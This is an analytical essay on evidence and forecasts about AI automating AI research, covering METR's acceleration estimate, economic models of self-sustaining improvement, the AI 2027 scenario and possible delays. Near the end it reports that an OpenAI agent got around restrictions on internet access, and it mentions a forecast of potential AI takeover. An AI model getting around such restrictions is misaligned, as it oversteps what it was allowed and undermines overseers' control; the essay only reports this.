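METR's November report on Anthropic has superseded the system card's estimate. METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. AECI scores for Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Zvi, METR's overall estimate is about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

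METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. In a passage that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. That is slightly below an AI-attributable acceleration of two, but the difference is well within the uncertainty.

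The estimate depends heavily on unreleased models, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October, which the investigators call Models 2, 3 and 4. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

A single jump is hard to rule out with only one year of data. If a company's score normally rises by 12 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 10, the score rises by 22 points that year, or 1.8 times the normal rate. It could go back to rising by 12 the next year. Zvi thinks the internal models rule out a single jump because scores kept rising quickly after Mythos. Those models make a lasting acceleration more likely, but they add only three data points, all from one company and measured on its own index.

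METR also saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can do little to evaluate this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic's McCandlish promised the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

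### What the public measures show

Epoch AI's public index shows no comparable doubling. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Even if the true pace had risen from 14 to 16 points a year, it would have increased by only about one-seventh.

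This is compatible with METR's finding, because Epoch tracks the best released model from any company, whereas METR's investigators tracked one company and included its unreleased models. A company that started behind could double its pace while the best public score kept rising at the old rate. Anthropic's index may also overstate the company's progress, since its researchers choose the benchmarks and may pay more attention to them when they train models.

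*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scores on this index rise by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, scores would therefore be expected to rise by about 15 points a year. Because a steady rise in scores already corresponds to exponential growth in effective computing power, an acceleration would have to show up as a line that bends upwards.

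The trend steepened once, in early 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's measurements, notes that both Epoch's index and METR's time horizon began to grow about twice as fast around then. AI-written code can't explain much of that change, because Claude still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025. So the pace of AI progress can double for other reasons, and METR's investigators were right to look for them.

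METR's time horizon ought to be a good way to detect another bend, but it has become hard to interpret. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate as software tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to a 50 per cent success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the 80 per cent horizon is read from the same curve at an 80 per cent success rate, so it is always much shorter. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 50 per cent horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80 per cent horizon was about three hours.

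METR needs tasks long enough to find where a model starts to fail. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. When a model completes most of those, the task length at which it succeeds half the time is near or beyond the longest tasks, and a few more passes or failures can move the estimate by hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

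Epoch's index can only roughly fill the gap. According to Naam, Epoch's rule of thumb is that five points on the index equal one doubling of the horizon. At 14 to 16 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. But this estimate isn't separate evidence of an acceleration, because it is calculated from the index.

METR introduced another measure in July, the expenditure horizon, which is meant to find the point where AI agents become more expensive than people. The Decoder notes that the paper doesn't cover Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so it provides little evidence yet about the latest models.

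### How well AI does research on its own

Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a program can grade, but a lot of AI research can't be graded that way. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues took two then-unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They then had each paper's authors grade the results, a method they call shadow evaluation.

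The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either research question. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same result. One strength of the design is that the papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers during training. But two papers are a very small sample, and an author may be slow to recognise an approach that differs from their own. It would also help to know how a good researcher new to the question would do in six days.

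Naam reports that in OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, the company's models succeeded without human intervention 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Success fell to about 80 per cent on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and this figure changed little over the first seven months of 2026. By Epoch's rule of thumb, GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed 80 per cent of the time on METR tasks that take a person around four hours, which is 16 times as long.

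Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest. He admits that the tasks aren't the same. They are also chosen differently, since METR gives every model the same tasks while OpenAI's staff decide what to delegate. If staff hand over harder 15-minute tasks as the models improve, the success rate can stay flat while the models get much better. Staff also step in when a model merely looks slow or is heading in a direction they dislike, and some of those tasks would have succeeded anyway. The records are good evidence that researchers still intervene a lot, but not that the models stopped improving.

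Other evidence suggests that AI is getting better at the decisions people still make themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of the choices Claude and human researchers made about how to proceed with AI research. Claude models from 2025 beat the humans 50 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This fits with what Kirgis and colleagues found, because choosing a sensible next step is a much narrower task than answering an open research question.

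### The condition for a loop that sustains itself

Unlike METR, Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

They derive their condition by following a small improvement once round the loop. Suppose a new model scores one point higher on Epoch's index and makes AI research 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both recently tripled each year, so 15 per cent more effort eventually yields about 15 per cent more efficiency. They also estimate that this gain raises the index by about one point (0.15 × 6.5, where 6.5 is the slope they take from Epoch's data). The first point has then led to a second, so the loop can continue without outside help.

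They next roughly estimate the actual gain. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when studies didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity with Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is roughly four. This is below 15 per cent, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

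At 9 per cent per point, one extra point from any source leads to about 0.56 of a point, then 0.32, then 0.18, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first. Outside improvements such as more chips would therefore have more than twice the effect they would have had without AI in the loop, but the effect of each one would eventually run out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses much the same condition as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. Improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

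The result depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows how the condition changes when one growth rate changes and everything else keeps the value Cunningham and colleagues used.

| Algorithmic efficiency per year | Research effort per year | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (their value) | 3 times (their value) | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |

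The Epoch essay on the drivers of AI progress gives a newer guess, a tenfold improvement in algorithms each year, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the existing estimates. With that figure and no other change, their 9 per cent would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Their paper can fairly be read as showing that the loop is within about a factor of two of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, on either side, if the fourfold gain is real.

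### Naam's estimate

Naam is more sceptical in his September 2026 essay on Smith's blog. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, each point of improvement in the chain above now leads to only 0.1 to 0.2 of a further point, and the whole chain adds 11 to 25 per cent to the original gain. AI would be a useful research tool, but progress would still come overwhelmingly from people, chips and money.

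His essay rests on four assumptions, which Smith summarises. The first is that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. The second is that AI research has diminishing returns, so each increase in capability speeds up research less than the one before. The third is that faster progress therefore needs exponentially more computing power and money. The fourth is that AI progress has shown no sign of accelerating so far.

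Naam's result is closer to that of Cunningham and colleagues than it looks, because most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much AI helps. In their formula, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak means that research productivity rose by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 over the same 16 points. Respondents to METR's survey reported that their gain from AI grew from 1.3-fold to twofold in the year to March 2026, an increase by a factor of about 1.5. Anyone who trusts that survey more than Anthropic's staff will therefore end up near Naam's range rather than near 9 per cent.

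METR's November report weakens the last of Naam's four assumptions, since he wrote before anyone had published evidence of a doubling from inside a laboratory. It bears less on the other three. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but thinks a runaway loop would need a major conceptual breakthrough.

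### Whether the loop is getting stronger

Both calculations give an average over a period when AI was improving quickly. An average of 9 per cent per point could mean that the gain was 9 per cent throughout, or that it rose from 3 per cent to 15 per cent, in which case the latest models would already meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been rising, and say their model does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

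Staff polls at Anthropic give a rough idea of what this would take. Reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the company's best internal model. At 15 per cent per point, a doubling corresponds to about four and a half points on the index. Taken at face value, the polls would meet the condition if the internal model is ahead of Mythos 5 by less than that, and would fall well short if it is ahead by nine points. But the polls are informal, and research needs more than labour, so doubling staff productivity less than doubles total research effort.

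Other writers doubt that the gain will keep rising. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that companies get more friction, loss and repetition as they add agents and computing power. Both arguments are reasons to expect less from the next tenfold increase in AI labour than from the last.

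The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. In the passages that Smith quotes, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI has suddenly become good at, where persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields uncover many easy results. He estimates that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work in a week. In the invented project above, speeding up all the human work 50-fold would cut the total time from 100 days to just under 22, only a 4.6-fold gain, because the experiments would take as long as before.

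Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which the loop becomes self-sustaining for a while and then stalls, because AI will be better at some parts of model training than at others. If training involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI learns to improve only one of them, cutting that process's computing to a tenth reduces the total by 45 per cent. Eliminating it would only halve the total. Some parts of training also have limited room for improvement. If the basic routines that run calculations on a chip already use 50 per cent of its capacity, research can at most double their efficiency.

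A spurt could also be confined to AI research. The loop requires only the ability to improve algorithms, which might advance faster than the skills most employers pay for. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration of this kind is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would show up first in software, mathematics and other work that computers can check.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the loop directly with a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises productivity. A trial of models one index point apart would be very unlikely to distinguish a gain of 15 per cent from one of 9 per cent, since the confidence intervals in METR's developer trials were between 24 and 47 percentage points wide. The difference would be easier to detect with models five points apart. Researchers with the better model should get about 2.2 times as much done if the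 loop sustains itself under the paper's assumptions, and about 1.5 times as much if the gain is still 9 per cent per point.

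## Could it happen within a few years?

The self-improvement loop may be within a factor of two of the threshold for sustaining itself, either above or below, so a small change in a forecaster's assumptions can move the predicted date by years. Forecasts also range over decades because forecasters are predicting different events. Kurzweil, for example, expected human-level AI around 2029 but the singularity only in 2045.

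*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists several of the oldest forecasts, which have a poor record. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the twentieth century, and Yudkowsky's singularity did not arrive in 2021. Vinge's window for greater-than-human intelligence runs until 2030. Both failed forecasts put the event too early, but forecasts that put it too late can't be proved wrong until it happens. The list would therefore contain no failures of that kind even if such forecasts were usually wrong.

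### *AI 2027* and its grades

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over all the coding at a leading company around the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. By then AI research is running 2,500 times as fast as it would without AI, according to Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critical essay on the scenario.

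Not everyone who wrote *AI 2027* thought 2027 was the most likely year. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but their best guess was slightly later by the time they published.

The scenario makes many numerical predictions, so it can be checked against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75 per cent. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the measures included and how they are combined.

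The takeoff in the story begins about 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, it would begin after about 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it would begin in mid-2027.

The conversion assumes that the rest of the story will also run at 65 or 75 per cent of its predicted pace. Most of the progress in the story comes after AI has taken over the research, and measurements from 2025 and early 2026 are weak evidence about that part. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would push the dates back unless AI compensated for it.

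Some of the scenario's other predictions have already proved wrong. It predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project thinks it would have heard if that had happened. The guess that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones was much closer, since the gap on Epoch's index was about seven months.

### The trouble with the original model

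The model behind the scenario projected METR's time horizon forward until it was long enough for a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do all of a company's coding faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. In 2025 an outside critic with a background in computational physics reviewed the model and its code and found serious problems.

The horizon at an 80 per cent success rate started at 15 minutes and initially took 4.5 months to double. In one version, which the forecasters gave a probability of about 40 per cent, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last. Those doubling times add up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, when the horizon becomes infinite. The starting value doesn't affect that date, so the curve would still have passed every threshold within 45 months if the AI systems of 2025 had managed only tasks that take a person a nanosecond.

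This is a strong objection, because it means the date depended largely on the shape of the curve and hardly at all on the ability of AI systems. The data couldn't justify that choice of shape either. METR had only 11 data points at the time. The critic fitted two different curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both fitted almost equally well. One curve reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months.

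The forecasters preferred a second, more complicated version of the model. Its write-up described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks from AI research. The simulations instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement, which differed a lot from the dates given by the curve.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several corrections and paid the critic $500. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, though they later added that the corrections might move their median forecast significantly. They also asked what better model people should use. The critic offered none and recommended plans that would work however fast AI develops. That is good advice where such plans exist, but a government deciding whether to act this year or in five years still needs an estimate.

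By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had moved closer to the critic's position. It wrote that the time-horizon method had huge weaknesses, because people strongly disagree about how far the trend should bend upwards. It also thought perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

### How the AI Futures forecasts moved in 2026

The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. It assumes that the excess of this factor over 1 grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

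The new model's forecast is less sensitive to its inputs than the old model's was, but it can still change by years. It predicts the automated coder in November 2027 if the doubling time is 3.5 months, and in spring 2030 if the uplift in August was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound.

The evidence for the doubling time is thin. It comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first figure is the median for 30 of Claude Code's heaviest users, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so they may not be comparable. The AI Futures Project allows for some bias in the answers, and Kokotajlo chose a slower doubling time than the surveys imply.

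Kokotajlo was struck that two other methods, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

A single judgement can also move the result noticeably. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, including faster growth in METR's measurements. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about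 six months.

METR's November report on Anthropic had a still larger effect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

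They reached their dates for the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Each point on Epoch's index adds more to research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of each task AI does | Late 2027 |
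| Davidson's simple model, if a software explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date, February, is also the least secure. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration that large by November. To get the February date, they kept the few simulations in which it happened and discarded the rest. If the acceleration has a cause missing from the model, those simulations could be a poor guide to what happens next. Lifland and colleagues offer possible explanations for the model's error but no firm conclusion, and warn that they published in a hurry.

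METR's estimate is very uncertain. If the overall speed-up is 1.3, at the bottom of METR's range, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI has made progress only 1.24 times as fast, and the August model needs much less correction. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index could exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period used for comparison. But METR notes that its estimate could be too low for the future, since automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

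The other methods offer little independent support, because most of them also use data from Anthropic. Halstead cites one piece of evidence from elsewhere, preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste. But the tasks had verifiable answers, and much of the taste that AI companies need concerns questions that don't have them.

Zvi thinks the move towards earlier dates is right but that some people are taking it too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody slowed down and there was still nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Christiano, whose essay gave slow takeoff its economic definition, now expects very rapid progress very soon. According to Zvi, Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants companies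 to pause.

### Clark's forecast of a successor built without people

Several months before METR's report, Clark wrote in *Import AI 455* that there was a "likely chance (60%+)" of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He meant an AI system powerful enough that it could plausibly build its own successor. Near the end of the essay, he gave a figure of about 60 per cent for a frontier model able to train a successor version of itself. He didn't expect this in 2026, and said he would give 30 per cent for 2027 if pushed. Both versions describe an ability, so the forecast could come true at a company that keeps people in charge of every training run.

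Clark's case rests on many tests of separate parts of AI research, where scores have risen quickly:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5% in September 2024 | 95.5% in December 2025 |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9% in October 2024 | 64.4% in February 2026 |
| Speeding up a small training program (Anthropic's test) | 2.9 times in May 2025 | 52 times in April 2026 |

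On the last of these, a human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. AI did less well on PostTrainBench, which compares small language models fine-tuned by AI agents with versions produced by AI companies' staff. By April the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, while the human versions scored 51 per cent.

Clark argues that such skills may be enough, because AI research is mostly unglamorous engineering. Researchers scale up a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and scale it up again. Ideas as important as the transformer are rare. AI systems with little creativity could therefore still advance the field, though more slowly than systems that could also come up with new ideas.

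He considered 2027 less likely because he thinks research needs some creativity, and AI had not yet shown it in a major way. In one of his examples, mathematicians used a Google model to attempt about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős. They came up with 13 solutions and judged one interesting.

The proofs of autumn 2026 weaken that reason for delay, at least in mathematics. But Clark had already warned that mathematics and computer science might be unusually well suited to AI. His tests have a similar limitation, since a program can score most of them. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open research questions, the agents did all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions. The evidence therefore supports Clark much more strongly on engineering than on research.

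Clark adds that failing to reach the milestone by the end of 2028 would reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current technology. That seems too strong. His own estimate implies about a 40 per cent chance of missing that date, and the reason could be an ordinary delay of a year or two.

OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, falls in the same period. The company had aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. OpenAI could likewise meet the 2028 target with people still heavily involved.

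A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, including Clark and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, was more tentative. According to Exame's report, *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, the paper mentions extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI could automate research projects that last months. A system that can complete such a project might still be unable to run a whole research programme.

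### Why surveys give later dates

Larger groups of forecasters usually give later dates, often for more demanding events. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, experts gave a median date of 2050, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 2047.

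Given that condition, the experts' answers imply only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent). This figure is approximate because it combines two separate medians. The definition excludes a petite singularity in AI research, which could happen while lawyers or managers were still better than AI at their own jobs, so someone could accept the panel's dates and still agree with Clark about 2028.

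The panel may also be too cautious. It answered before the autumn's proofs and METR's report, and the institute itself says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

In late July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second milestone is harder partly because it requires robotics, including the assembly of a model car. AI that could do all of AI research would not necessarily be able to assemble one.

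Changing only the wording of a survey question can change the answers by decades. In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked AI academics when machines would outperform people at every task, and when machines could fully take over every occupation. The median answers were 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. Most respondents had probably not worked out a consistent view, and neither date deserves much weight.

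Experts seem to agree more on whether an intelligence explosion is possible than on when it might happen. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports on a 2025 study of 25 AI experts' views. 23 thought an intelligence explosion could follow if AI took over AI research, and 20 described the risk as "severe and urgent". The sample is small, and "could" does not specify a date or probability.

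### A model in which the current wave fades

Jin and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from the AI Futures Project. They argue that AI develops in waves, each of which follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling. Their formula adds several such curves together:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

L(t) is the total number of notable AI systems built by year t, and a₀ is the starting value. For each wave, aᵢ is the ceiling, mᵢ is the year of fastest growth and wᵢ sets how long the wave lasts. Fitting the model to data from 1950 to 2023 gives three waves. The current one grows fastest around 2024 and approaches its ceiling around 2040. A similar fit to the number of AI papers gives a similar peak and a decline from about 2035. Jin and colleagues therefore think a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future without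 a fundamental breakthrough.

The model fits the past extremely well, accounting for 99.96 per cent of the variation in the number of systems, but it is of very little use for predicting AI's future abilities. The data are counts of systems and papers, so a year in which companies released fewer but far more capable systems would look like a slowdown.

In the first half of a logistic curve, growth is still speeding up and the curve looks much like an exponential. The data stop in 2023, before the supposed midpoint, so they contain no direct evidence of the slowdown, and small changes in the last few points could move the estimated ceiling a long way. The date of 2040 also depends on the convention that a wave ends when it reaches about 97 per cent of its ceiling.

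Jin and colleagues offer some separate evidence that data and chips could become scarce. They fit similar curves to the number of internet users and to the number of transistors in new graphics chips, and both curves approach saturation after 2035. Even if those curves are right, there would still be plenty of time for a burst of progress before 2030.

### Which way forecasters have erred

Recent forecasts have erred in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 and early 2026 than occurred, according to its authors' own grading. The model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland suspected at the time that it was too aggressive and chose 2030 to allow for unknown problems. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate.

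By November, the forecasts that were wrong had mostly predicted progress that was too slow. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Lifland and colleagues now calculate that AI's effect on research speed is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had estimated that it was further behind the scenario than most other measures.

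A swing like that within three months could mean that progress really jumped, or that the measurements are too rough to support a forecast to the nearest year. Probably both are partly true. Halstead's model gave a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. In August he judged this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 per cent, which seems sensible given this record.

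### What could delay it

Second Thoughts lists conditions that a timeline like the one in *AI 2027* needs. People must first build AI that can do most of AI research, without much help from AI. That AI must then speed up research enormously, become good at a wide range of tasks, and improve with little feedback from the world outside the laboratory.

The essay describes how AI might speed up research 2,500-fold. The AI would choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each, avoid mistakes that would have wasted half of them, and need only a twenty-fifth of the computing power for each. Together, these gains give 10 × 5 × 2 × 25 = 2,500. Any one of them would be remarkable, but even if each were only twofold, research would run 16 times as fast.

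Lack of outside feedback could matter most when AI is used for work other than AI research. Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, has spent two decades testing cars on real roads. When it rented a parking lot beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco, its idle cars filled the lot at night and honked at one another, which nobody seems to have anticipated. An AI system that had to learn to run a hospital or a business might need years of such experience, even if it could improve its own algorithms quickly.

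Chips and electricity set a slower limit. Epoch AI put the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. If the largest site's power tripled every year, it would reach about 26 gigawatts by 2029. Companies can reduce that need with more efficient chips or by spreading a training run across several sites, but such growth could not go on for long. A burst in 2027 or 2028 would mostly use data centres that already exist or are being built, so power shortages are a better reason to expect a burst to level off early than to expect no burst at all.

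METR saw no significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but that finding covers only the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR is not confident in the conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

Training time also limits how fast a takeoff can be. In August the AI Futures Project began to simulate the training run that a company needs before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its model. Halstead also allowed for steps that the model may have missed and that must happen one after another. In a quarter of his simulations, going from an automated coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything can't take less than six months.

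Companies and governments could also delay AI on purpose. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, ETV Bharat reports. In his essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", he hoped to gain "an extra year or two". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it.

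*Path to Astra* says that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and delayed its largest planned training run for longer, resuming it on 28 August. In September OpenAI paused further training after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But Zvi's *AI #197* notes that GPT-6.2 Astra was available by early December. At twice the old rate of progress, a company that pauses for two weeks loses about a month of progress at the old rate. METR measured Anthropic's acceleration during the same months in which Amodei published his appeal.

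More recent proposals might have a larger effect. In a second essay, Amodei sets out five things that AI legislation should include and lists steps that Anthropic has taken on its own. OpenAI has proposed tracking the perplexity of its base models to help pace frontier AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so it falls as the model improves. It would be a convenient common measure, but a base model has not yet had its later training, and a company could make large gains in that training without changing the score.

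Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. If an agreement delayed a superhuman AI researcher from 2027 to 2029, that would not prove those forecasts wrong. Clark did not make his forecast conditional on companies' speed, so the same delay could make it wrong.
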